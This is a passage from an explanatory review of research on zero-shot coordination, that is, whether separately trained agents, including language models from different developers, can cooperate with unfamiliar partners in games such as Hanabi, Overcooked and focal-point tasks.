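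The high-entropy method's two-player score is higher than those of off-belief learning, K-level reasoning and both of Muglich's methods. It is only slightly higher than the 24.30 that Forkel and colleagues' own version of off-belief learning reached, but one run of that version took more than 240 hours, compared with more than 40 for the high-entropy method.

Agents with high and similar coefficients worked together almost perfectly, so developers don't need to choose exactly the same value. They still have to find the right range, which depends on the game and the network. Agents that remembered only their latest observation needed much higher coefficients than agents with a longer memory. These tests paired agents with the same network design, so they don't show whether agents with different designs would work together.

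Sometimes there is no good range. Forkel and colleagues give an example with these payoffs:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

Two strangers would do best if both took the third action, which would score 2. But with a partner who chooses at random, the first and second actions each score 1 on average and the third only 2/3. High-entropy agents therefore choose equally between the first two, with no arbitrary preference for either, and average 1.5 because they miss the third action, the only one that stands out.

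Actions that rely on a dependable partner have a similar problem. Forkel and colleagues changed the game with the pet so that removing the barrier lost 3 points, and high-entropy agents learned to remove it. When removing it lost 8 points, the agents ended the game for 1 point, although removing the barrier would still have left a total of 2. With so much randomness in training, Alice could not count on Bob to name the animal he saw. In the card game Yōkai, agents played as well with unfamiliar partners as with familiar ones only when the entropy bonus was so large that they could no longer learn to play well.

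### Looking where the partner looks

None of these methods lets agents agree on one of several interchangeable cards, the task where other-play agents could only guess. People might solve this by watching each other's eyes until they settle on the same card. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives agents a similar ability with MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot Teaming).

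Each agent's network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the scene. At every step, the agent also receives its partner's previous map. MATE keeps other-play's shuffling, so the training program translates the map into the receiving agent's labels. A further term in training rewards the agent for attending to the objects its partner will look at next:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2T} \sum_{i=1}^{2} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_{e} q_t^j(e) \log p_t^i(e).$$

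Here $T$ is the number of steps, $p_t^i(e)$ is the share of agent $i$'s attention on object $e$, and $q_t^j(e)$ is larger for objects that partner $j$ will attend to sooner. Training minimizes this quantity.

In the five-card matching game, agents have seven steps to align their attention before choosing. MATE agents matched 87% of the time with their own partners and 82% with partners from other runs (chance is 20%). Self-play pairs match every time, so making agents compatible across runs lowered their match rate with their own partners by about 13 percentage points. No entropy coefficient raised cross-play above chance in this game.

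Agents that saw each other's attention maps still matched no more often than chance when training left out the term that ties attention to objects. Without the shuffling, agents went back to private conventions and matched perfectly with their own partners but only by chance with others. Agents that couldn't see their partner's map also stayed at chance.

MATE also helped when agents had to choose which of several apples to collect together. It raised the cross-play score from 0.229 under ordinary self-play to 0.446, and the self-play score from 0.356 to 0.460. The benefit was less clear in the Demo Cook Simple kitchen of OvercookedV2. MATE averaged 132 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 125 for high-entropy training and 117 for other-play, but the margins of error were wide. With familiar partners, it scored 143, lower than the 168 for ordinary self-play. The cooks' views overlapped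 for only about two-thirds of the game, which limited how often they could use each other's attention.

MATE requires more agreement between developers than the other methods. Developers need to know the symmetries, decide which objects matter and supply a detector for those objects during training. While acting, each agent must also show its attention maps to its partners in a format they can read. Agents from different runs of the same code already use the same format, but rival developers would have to agree on one.

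## Does training with many different partners help?

Other-play, off-belief learning and related methods are designed to make separate training runs reach the same policy. Population-based training instead prepares one agent for partners with different policies. Developers first build a set of partners and then train a new agent to score well with all of them, hoping that any new partner will resemble one of these. The developers don't have to agree on anything with other developers, and most versions of the method don't need a list of symmetries.

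### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple version called Fictitious Co-Play and tested it in Overcooked. They trained 32 self-play agents from different seeds and kept three copies of each, saved before training, when the agent reached half its final reward, and at the end of training. Agents from different seeds learn different conventions, and the earlier copies provide less skilled partners without extra training.

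A new agent then trains with all 96 partners. If the partners are $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, the training looks for the policy with the highest average score, known as the best response to the population:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi, \pi_k).$$

The partners stop learning at this stage, so the new agent has to adjust to them. In population play, an older method, all the agents learn together. Strouse and colleagues explain that this encourages the agents to play the same way, so the group is little more varied than a self-play pair.

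To find out which partners mattered, the team repeated the training with only the 32 finished agents, and again with finished agents that had different network designs. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game with new partners, across five kitchens.

| New partner | All three copies | Finished agents only | Finished agents, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
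| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Leaving the less skilled copies out of training cut the score with the human imitator by more than half. Practice with less skilled partners may therefore matter at least as much as practice with different conventions. This would fit Gessler and colleagues' finding that agents fail in the original Overcooked kitchens largely because they meet unfamiliar situations.

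Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method and, after every two games, said which partner they preferred. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent had the highest average score, and people preferred that agent to each alternative. It used the kitchen's two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. It also moved around more, which suggests that it got stuck behind its human partner less often.

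One of the alternatives had trained with an imitation of human players. Beating it does not show that human data is unnecessary, because a better imitation might have produced a stronger agent. The team had recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and used half of that data to build the imitation.

### Partners that differ in kind

Self-play agents trained with different random seeds can still learn similar strategies. In *PopGen*'s Overcooked experiments, the self-play agents mostly handled onions, so a Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with them rarely needed to fetch any. It put no onions in the pot when paired with new partners, and it scored zero with the least compatible of its four test partners.

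Several methods therefore reward partners for being different. Trajectory diversity (TrajeDi) compares whole records of play. As *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) sets out the method, it trains $n$ partners and a best response $\pi_{BR}$ together to maximise

$$J(\pi_{BR}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[ J_{XP}(\pi_{BR}, \pi_i) + J(\pi_i) \right].$$

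$J(\pi_{BR})$ and $J(\pi_i)$ are self-play scores, and $J_{XP}$ is the score when the best response plays with partner $i$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is larger when the partners' games are easier to tell apart, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Maximum-entropy training instead raises the entropy of the population's average policy, which is higher when partners choose different actions in the same situation.

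*PopGen* objects that such measures can count two cooks as different because they walk different routes, even when both only carry onions. It instead has a language model describe distinct styles of play in words and then write a program for each. In Overcooked, agents trained with only one or two styles scored about zero with at least one test partner. Adding a fourth style raised the average score by 34%, but further styles added little. The test partners were hand-written programs, and the worst-partner scores varied widely between runs, so it is unclear how well these agents would play with people.

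Developers can also make partners differ by changing what earns them a reward. In random reward shaping, each self-play pair gets its own random bonuses, which give it a bias towards certain behaviour. State blocking, which Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, proposed in May 2026, uses penalties instead. The training program picks a situation $\tilde{s}$ and penalises partners for entering it:

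$$\tilde{R}(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') - \alpha \quad \text{if } s' = \tilde{s}.$$

Partners penalized for entering a square in the kitchen have to find another way to do the job. The penalty also applies more weakly to nearby situations, and the program gradually stops blocking situations that the task depends on, such as picking up a plate. The penalty never applies to the main agent, which trains partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself.

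Cross-environment cooperation varies the task instead of the partner, by repeatedly changing the kitchen's layout during training. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues proposed it in *Cross-Environment Cooperation Enables Zero-Shot Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025). A habit such as always leaving onions on the middle counter is useless in a kitchen without one, so agents have more reason to learn how to work around each other in general. Kang and colleagues compared this method with state blocking.

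The table gives Kang and colleagues' average scores for each method when agents from separate runs play together. In the first task, Multi-Destination Spread, four agents must go to four different goals. The other tasks are Overcooked kitchens. Kang and colleagues did not include cross-environment cooperation in the first task, so it has no score there.

| Method | Four goals | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
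|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 77 | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 236 | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| Maximum entropy | 128 | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| Cross-environment cooperation | – | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | 957 | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |
| *Self-play with own partners* | *990* | *158* | *287* | *253* | *200* |

Every method improved on self-play, but only state blocking did well at the four-goal task. Four agents can divide four goals among themselves in 24 ways, and the other methods' populations apparently covered too few of them. Cross-environment cooperation beat Fictitious Co-Play in only one of the four kitchens, although it trained for 100 times as many steps.

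The size of these improvements depends on the baseline. In Forced Coordination, Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents averaged 138 with partners from other training runs, while Kang and colleagues' averaged 10, although both groups' agents scored about 200 with their own training partners. Kang and colleagues also tuned their own method, state blocking, separately for each task, but used settings from earlier projects for the methods they compared it with. They report that state blocking performed best with partners trained by other methods and, in a separate trial with 40 people, in all five kitchens. People collided with its agents less often per delivery and rated them as smoother to work with.

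### What variety cannot settle

The lever game shows why a varied population may still not lead to a common choice. If the self-play partners are spread evenly over the nine levers worth 1, an agent that pulls any one of these levers matches only a ninth of its partners, and it has no reason to try the lever with a different payoff.

Adding untrained partners, as Fictitious Co-Play does, makes no difference, because a full-value lever still gives a slightly higher average reward when the partner pulls at random. Hu and colleagues had to use other-play, which shuffles the levers' labels during training, to get agents to choose the odd lever.

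In a real population, the partners won't be spread perfectly evenly across the levers. Among 32 self-play partners, some lever will be the most common by chance, and the best response is to pull it. A second developer's population will probably have a different favourite. If each of the nine levers is equally likely to be the favourite, the two developers' agents will match only one time in nine, even though each trained with many partners. Training with a population can prepare an agent for several rules, but it gives separate developers no reason to settle on the same one.

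An agent may not need a common rule if its training covers the conventions it is likely to meet. Whether training can cover them depends on how many the task allows. Strouse and colleagues found that 32 self-play partners were enough in Overcooked, but warned that harder games might need an unrealistically large number. Gessler and colleagues got weak results in OvercookedV2 with a small population of partners.

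*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines population size in Hanabi. With ordinary methods, each partner needs its own network and store of past games. On a server with 128 GB of memory, trajectory diversity and maximum-entropy training could fit only one partner in memory for the five-player game. The paper's method, Scalable Population Training (ScaPT), puts all the partners in one network with a small separate output module for each, and rewards the modules for acting differently. Without that reward, the partners soon acted alike and cross-play scores fell.

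Hui and colleagues also gave the two older methods this kind of network to make the comparison fair. The next table shows average scores in the two-player game. Each population method used five training partners, and the 40 strangers came from four ordinary self-play methods.

| Method | With other runs of the same method | With 40 self-play strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
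| Off-belief learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| Trajectory diversity | 15.95 | 14.13 |
| Maximum entropy | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-belief learning scored by far the highest when agents from its own runs played together, and the lowest when they played with the strangers. Its agents share a way of reading hints that ordinary self-play agents don't follow. The population methods did better with the strangers, but their lead over other-play is smaller than their standard errors of about three points. They also train with partners much like these strangers, so this test favors them.

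In the five-player game, scores with strangers rose with the number of training partners and then fell.

| Training partners | Trajectory diversity | Maximum entropy | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

The fall in scores at 15 partners is about the size of the margins of error, but it appears for all three methods. Even if it is due to chance, the results show no sign that adding more partners would bring the scores near 25.

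Better-chosen partners may help more than a larger number of them. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model on games played by an existing population, then uses the model to generate new partners. Agents trained with the generated partners did better with real people than agents trained with the original populations. But when an original population had never learned to cook with tomatoes, the generated partners didn't use tomatoes either, and the resulting agents played poorly with people.

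### Recognising a partner's convention

An agent that has practised with several conventions still has to work out which one a stranger follows. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone and colleagues, 2010) sets out this problem, which is central to ad hoc teamwork. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a two-round lever game. All ten levers are worth 1, and a given teammate pulls the same lever in both rounds. The agent sees its teammate's first choice before the second round.

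Hammond and colleagues trained an ordinary best response with five teammates, each of which pulled a different lever. In training, the agent matched its teammate a fifth of the time in the first round and always in the second, an average of 1.2 matches over the two rounds. When tested with ten teammates that covered all ten levers, it matched a tenth of the time in the first round and half the time in the second, an average of 0.6. It had learned to recognise the five levers from training but not the general rule of copying the teammate.

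Symmetry-breaking augmentations teach this rule by relabelling the game for the learning agent during training. If the training teammates are $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, the agent learns

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \ \mathbb{E}_{k,\ \phi \sim \Phi}\left[ J(\phi(\pi), \pi_k) \right].$$

The shuffling resembles other-play's but has a different purpose. In other-play, both partners are learning, so the shuffle stops them from forming a convention based on labels. Here the teammate already has a fixed convention, and shuffling makes one teammate that always pulls the third lever look to the agent like ten teammates with different habits. The agent learned to copy whatever lever it saw and scored 1.1 with both old and new teammates, the highest possible expected score when the first round is a guess.

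Relabelling Hanabi's five colours can produce 120 versions of each teammate. Hammond and colleagues trained agents with a few existing self-play agents and tested them with the rest. The table shows average scores for two families of self-play agent, SAD and independent Q-learning (IQL).

| Training teammates | SAD: best response | SAD: with augmentation | IQL: best response | IQL: with augmentation |
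|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.15 | 9.12 | 11.52 | 11.84 |
| 6 | 13.09 | 15.40 | 15.04 | 16.08 |
| All but 2 | 14.69 | 16.34 | 15.34 | 15.95 |

Both versions scored much higher than the 2.52 points that Hu and colleagues' SAD agents averaged with one another. With six SAD teammates in training, augmentation added more than two points, and the augmented agent outscored an ordinary best response trained with 11 of the 13 SAD agents. Augmentation made no significant difference with other-play teammates, which have no colour code to relabel.

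The agents gave fewer colour hints, since a colour hint might mean anything to a stranger, and passed on information in other ways. This suggests that they learned more than how to decode colour hints. The change lowered their scores with off-belief agents, which need explicit colour information for about 65% of the cards they play. Training for partners with unpredictable codes can therefore make an agent worse with partners that take hints literally.

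*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* found that a single best response may stop adapting as the population grows. It can settle on a compromise that works tolerably with everyone, because this is easier to learn than recognising each partner and responding differently. The proposed remedy trains several specialists. It first groups partners by how well they play together, using the ratio

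$$s(A,B) = \frac{2\,XP(\pi_A, \pi_B)}{XP(\pi_A, \pi_A) + XP(\pi_B, \pi_B)},$$

which is 1 when two runs score as well together as they do apart. It then trains one specialist for each group. During play, a further set of networks predicts what the partner intends to do next, such as picking up an onion. One network has learned from all the groups and the others from one group each. The agent uses the specialist for the group whose predictions come closest to those of the general network.

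This method matched or beat a single best response in six of seven Overcooked kitchens when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. In Counter Circuit, increasing the population from 5 to 75 improved both methods, but the specialists gained more. The test partners, like the training partners, had trained with randomly altered rewards, so these results don't show how well the method recognises partners trained in a different way.

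### The cost of finding out

At the start of each game, the method has no information about its partner, so it picks a specialist at random. This is harmless in Overcooked, where a few wasted steps matter little. Whether an agent can rely on learning during play depends on how much damage its early mistakes do and how long it has to use what it learns.

The same source includes a signalling game in which a player can learn a partner's code in a few rounds. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. Bob can guess the number, winning 1 if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or he can pass and score 0. Either way, he then sees the number. Suppose Alice uses a fixed code that gives each number its own letter, and all 24 such codes are equally likely. If there were only one round, Bob would do best to pass, because a guess would lose him half a point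 on average. Over 16 rounds, he can pass the first time he sees each of three letters and work out the fourth by elimination. He can then guess correctly in the remaining rounds, for a total of about 13.

Bob's lessons are free because he can pass and still see the answer. Suppose instead that an agent learns its partner's convention only by trying one of two equally likely options. A match earns 1, a mismatch loses $c$, and a safe action earns 0.5 with any partner but reveals nothing. If one try is enough to identify the convention, guessing once and then following it through the rest of an $n$-round meeting earns on average

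$$\frac{1-c}{2} + (n-1).$$

Playing safe throughout earns $n/2$, so guessing is better only if $n > 1 + c$. If the penalty for a mismatch, $c$, is 1, three rounds are enough. If it is 100, the meeting has to last more than 101 rounds. Two vehicles that approach each other once on a narrow road have no later rounds in which to make up for a crash. In Hanabi, a team that makes three mistakes loses the game, which helps explain why Hammond and colleagues' agents avoided ambiguous hints instead of testing what they meant.

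### When both partners adapt

These calculations all assume that the partner's policy stays fixed. The partners in Fictitious Co-Play have stopped learning, and the teammates in Hammond and colleagues' work keep their conventions. If two developers both train their agents to adjust to strangers, and those agents are then paired, each will be trying to adjust to a partner that is trying to adjust to it.

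Suppose two such agents choose between two levers and start with different ones. If each copies the other's last choice, they swap levers and keep missing for as long as both follow this rule. If only one copies, they match in the next round. If each switches with probability one half, they have an even chance of matching in each round and need two further rounds on average. Adapting therefore creates a new coordination problem, deciding who adapts. A visible difference between the agents could settle it, but only if both draw the same conclusion from it, as in Treutlein and colleagues' game with different roles.

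Kang and colleagues' cross-play scores offer some indirect evidence, because both agents in each pair had learned to fit in with others. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored about as well with agents from other training runs as with copies of themselves, so they seem to have few private conventions. But two copies scored lower than a self-play pair, averaging 103 compared with 158 in Counter Circuit and 159 compared with 287 in Coordination Ring. Each agent may be waiting for the other to lead, though they may also play less efficiently because they trained with so many unskilled partners.

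An agent that trains with a population of partners also seems to benefit from practising with copies of itself. In Hanabi, Hui and colleagues got their worst results when the main agent practised only with the population, and their best when it also practised with copies of itself. In Counter Circuit, removing the copies from Kang and colleagues' method lowered the cross-play score from 168 to 69. But the copies come from the same training run, so they can also settle who gives way by a private convention.

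## Do agents built by different developers make the same choices?

Most published cross-play scores come from agents that one team trained with one program, changing only the random seed. Two companies would also write their own code and might choose different training methods. If their agents ran on language models, those models could come from different developers. Researchers have tested each of these differences, mostly one at a time. So far, agents have coordinated well despite differences in code, but badly when their training methods differed.

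### One method, different code

A published method leaves many details to whoever programs it. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested whether such details matter for other-play, which shuffles the partners' labels during training. They used the card game Yōkai and proximal policy optimisation, a common learning algorithm that limits how far a single update can change the policy. They tried three kinds of neural network and two entropy coefficients, then varied smaller settings such as the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights, the number of hidden layers and the discount on later rewards. They trained each of the 22 resulting implementations with eight seeds, giving 176 policies.

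Eleven implementations averaged less than 5 points with their own partners, so the researchers dropped them. They tested the other eleven with cross-implementation cross-play, which pairs agents from different versions of the code. For implementations $k$ and $m$ with $S$ seeds each, the score is

$$XIXP(k, m) = \frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{i,j} XP(\pi_{k_i}, \pi_{m_j}).$$

Agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 points (95% confidence interval 4.75 to 4.94). Agents that shared an implementation and differed only in seed averaged 4.89 (4.61 to 5.17). Wolski and colleagues conclude that the usual test between seeds is a reasonable substitute for the test between implementations, which takes more resources. If the two averages are independent, these intervals are still consistent with a gap of about a third of a point.

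Agents can have private conventions even when the scores are equal. Suppose every run of every implementation learned to drive on the left or the right at random. Agents would match half the time whether or not they shared an implementation, so the two averages would be equal. The comparison shows only whether different code adds to the mismatch that different seeds already cause. In Yōkai, the cross-play scores tended to fall into separate clusters, as we would expect if some runs had still learned incompatible conventions.

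The test is also narrower than pairing agents from two companies. One team wrote all 22 versions for one game, using one base algorithm and one coordination method. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other games, for Q-learning or for off-belief learning. The settings they varied mostly affect how an agent learns. Independent developers could also differ on which symmetries to shuffle or how to present the game to the agent. Such choices can matter more, as they did in the cooking game OvercookedV2 when a view centred on each cook replaced a fixed map of the kitchen.

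### Different training methods

Developers who haven't agreed on a method face a harder test. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, call it inter-algorithm cross-play, as opposed to the usual intra-algorithm cross-play between runs of one method. If $\alpha$ is a training method and $\beta$ is drawn from the other methods in the pool, the score for $\alpha$ is

$$J_{\text{inter}}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim \alpha,\ \pi_j \sim \beta \neq \alpha}\left[ J(\pi_i, \pi_j) \right].$$

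They collected 128 agents for two-player Hanabi, trained by nine methods, and had every pair play 2,500 games, nearly 41 million games in all. Earlier projects supplied 104 of the agents. One of the nine methods was value decomposition networks (VDN), a self-play method that treats the team's expected score as a sum with one term for each player. The last column of the table gives scores only with partners trained by the three ordinary self-play methods, those in the first three rows.

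| Training method | Own partner | Same method | Other methods | Ordinary self-play methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 | – |
| VDN | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 | – |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD with both | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
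| SAD with Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| SAD with the prediction task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Off-belief learning has the best score when its agents are paired with each other and the worst when they are paired with other kinds of agents. Hui and colleagues found the same contrast with a different set of partners.

Other-play has the same problem in a milder form. Adding it to agents that already had the prediction task helped them only with partners whose developers had made the same choice. Their score stayed at 13.1 with agents trained by other methods and fell slightly with ordinary self-play agents.

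Among agents trained by ordinary self-play methods, sharing a method made little or no difference. Independent Q-learning agents scored 11.9 with one another and 11.1 with other kinds of agent. SAD agents did better with other kinds of agent, probably because some of those partners had less rigid conventions.

Any-Play is Lucas and Allen's own attempt to prepare agents for partners trained by other methods. At the start of each training game, one player receives a random number $z$ and plays in a style that depends on it. The other player doesn't see the number and has to infer it from what happens in the game. Both players receive the reward

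$$R = R_{\text{game}} + \lambda \log q(z \mid o),$$

where $q(z \mid o)$ is the probability that the second player's network gives to the correct number after observing $o$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this bonus. The first player benefits from making its styles easy to tell apart, and the second gets practice with all of them. Only the second player is used after training. The idea resembles population-based training, except that one network plays the whole population.

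Agents trained with Any-Play and the prediction task scored best with unfamiliar kinds of partner, but their scores were still low. They averaged 14.2 out of 25 with agents trained by other methods and 7.4 with ordinary self-play agents. With their own partners, they scored about 1.5 points lower than agents trained with the prediction task alone.

The number of styles needs tuning too. Lucas and Allen tried one to six styles in the game where one player sees a pet and the other has to guess what it is. With four styles, agents from ten separate runs all learned to rely on removing the barrier and scored 5 with one another. With any other number, some pairs failed. The first player has exactly four actions, so signalling one of four styles used all the information its choice of action could convey and left none for a private code about the pet. In Hanabi, 16 or 64 styles worked well, depending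 on the network.

A developer would have trouble predicting these results from its own tests. Across the nine methods, a method's score with other methods had a correlation of −0.23 with its self-play score and 0.24 with its same-method cross-play score. Nine methods are too few to establish either relationship, but they don't support the idea that a high in-house score carries over to play with other developers' agents.

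Lucas and Allen warn that inter-algorithm scores also depend on which agents are in the pool. All 104 of the older agents used Q-learning, 92 built on VDN, and 74 used SAD. The Any-Play agents used code adapted from the same family of projects. Most of these agents are therefore technically similar, and agents from companies with less in common might do worse. As a rough comparison, the winning scores in an open Hanabi competition in 2018 and 2019 were 20.6 in the track where agents played with copies of themselves and 13.2 in the one with mixed partners.

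### Can language models find the same focal point?

Language models might be able to use focal points, which the strict version of zero-shot coordination rules out. Their developers train them on large amounts of human writing, much of it presumably the same, so models from different companies have some representation of what "Saturday night" means.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions that Nicholas Bardsley, Robert Sugden and colleagues had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. There were 14 questions for each city. One Nottingham question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The players had to do one of three things:

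- pick any option;
- guess what a partner would pick;
- coordinate with a partner who was also trying to coordinate.

The models answered each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orderings of the options. In the standard version of the last two tasks, the prompt told them their partner was another language model.

The coordination index is the probability that two randomly chosen answers agree. If $n_j$ of $n$ answers choose option $j$ and there are $K$ options, the index and its normalised version are

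$$CI = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{n_j(n_j - 1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad NCI = K \cdot CI.$$

With five options, the normalised index is about 1 if everyone answers at random and 5 if everyone gives the same answer. The table shows the average for people, for a group of three Llama models from Meta, and for a group of two Qwen models from Alibaba.

| City and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
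| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People chose almost at random when free to pick and agreed much more when trying to coordinate. The models gave similar answers even when nobody had mentioned a partner, and asking them to coordinate changed their scores much less than people's. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from similar tendencies rather than from reasoning about what a partner would choose.

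Aharon and colleagues also examined a mixed group of seven models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. This group did about as well as people in Amsterdam, but people in Nottingham did clearly better than the group when they had to guess or coordinate. Models from one family agreed with each other substantially more than models in the mixed group did. We would expect this if each developer's models had somewhat different focal points.

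The family scores can't establish that, though, because they pool all of a family's answers before counting matches. About a third of the answer pairs in the Llama score, and half of those in the Qwen score, come from the same model answering twice, so the scores mix agreement between related models with each model's consistency with itself. Even so, related models did not always beat people. Aharon and colleagues say people stayed ahead on the Nottingham guessing and coordination tasks, although Llama scored slightly higher on both in their own figures.

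### Picking the first option

Some of the agreement may also come from the order of the options. The models often picked the first option, sometimes explaining that another language model would probably do the same. This works only if both partners see the list in the same order. If each sees five options in a separate random order, two models that always pick the first will match one time in five, no better than chance.

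This habit could raise scores because of how the test was designed. Suppose all the models saw the same three orderings and always picked the first option. Two answers would come from the same ordering, and so agree, a third of the time. When the orderings differed, the first options would still match about a fifth of the time. Overall, the answers would agree in about 47% of cases, giving a normalised index of 2.3, close to the Nottingham scores in the table. Models with no shared sense of what stands out could therefore score about as well as these did. The habit does not fully explain the scores, because the models had clear preferences of their own on some questions.

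Aharon and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found that more reasoning did not reliably improve results and sometimes made them worse. At higher settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long analysis and then picked the first option anyway. Reasoning alone may not reveal which option a partner will choose, as with two identical levers.

The models also tended to choose different options from people. When people in Nottingham guessed which of 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 a partner would choose, they mostly guessed 2000. Many models chose 1979, the only prime number in the list. From a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people tended to choose Florida. When a prompt recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. With that prompt,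 their index on the coordination task was 2.86, almost the same as the 2.88 for people. The models agreed with each other about as well as people did, but a model that chose Ontario would have failed to coordinate with a person who chose Florida.

Pooling answers from people and GPT-oss-120B confirms that their focal points differ. When Aharon and colleagues did this, the normalised index for the coordination task was 0.54 lower than for people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. Only about half the pairs in such a mixture consist of a person and a model, so the mismatch within those pairs must be larger than the overall drop suggests.

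A prompt about local culture made the models' choices more similar. In the coordination task, the prompt told each model that it and its partner were from the city in question, and that the partner was a person. The Llama score for coordination in Nottingham rose from 2.50 to 2.66 and the Qwen score from 2.14 to 2.31, with much larger gains in Amsterdam. Nearly all the models chose Saturday night in the question about times of the week when given the prompt. With high reasoning, GPT-oss-120B sometimes relied too heavily on the local context and chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year. Developers would also have to give their agents compatible instructions, which requires some agreement in advance.

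These results come mostly from open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are better evidence about how models choose than about how often the newest models would agree.

### Deciding who gets what

Picking the same option is easier when no player prefers one over another. Aharon and colleagues also used the Bargaining Table, a game closer to a dispute over property. Two players each have a square on a nine-by-nine board, with several disks of different values scattered across it. Without talking, each player assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. With five disks, there are 32 ways to agree on the whole board, and the two players prefer different ones.

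A simple rule is to give each disk to the nearest player. Distance is then the cue, as possession is in the Hawk-Dove game. The researchers compared GPT-oss-120B with this rule and others by pairing its choices with recorded choices from 93 students. Over ten games, pairs of students earned a combined average of 51.5 points. When the model took the first seat, the total was 60.8, compared with 65.6 for the nearest-player rule. Two players who each claimed everything would have lost a combined 41.6 points.

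The model therefore divided disputed goods in a way that suited people fairly well. Size made a large difference, even between two OpenAI models. With the standard prompt, the human side averaged 32.0 points alongside GPT-oss-120B but only 18.8 alongside the smaller GPT-oss-20B. There were also signs of differences between developers, as the Llama and Qwen models were less cooperative than GPT-oss with the same prompt and kept slightly more for themselves. But the models played with recorded human choices, not with one another, so the test does not show whether two developers' models would agree on who gets a disk.

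### Relatives with different driving rules

Models with a common origin can still end up with incompatible conventions. In a driving experiment, researchers trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to make way for emergency vehicles. One learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, which the researchers described as the Indian convention. GPT-4 generated the training examples, and people reviewed them. During the test, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images described each traffic scene to both models, and each chose an action.

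The unspecialised models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised models failed in 31 of 40. A small amount of extra training apparently overrode whatever default the two drivers shared.

Both drivers in this experiment came from the same base model, and the researchers deliberately gave them opposite rules. The experiment therefore shows what happens when conventions clash, but not how often independent developers would choose clashing conventions. It also didn't include a pair of specialised models trained on the same country's rules, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the clash and how much from the specialised training.

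### When agents can talk

The drivers could not tell each other which way they would turn. Agents that can talk first may not need a prior convention. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 32 language models cooperate when they can talk. Two agents had to find a path through a six-by-six maze. Each received a map with about half of the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, but they could write to each other freely for up to 50 turns.

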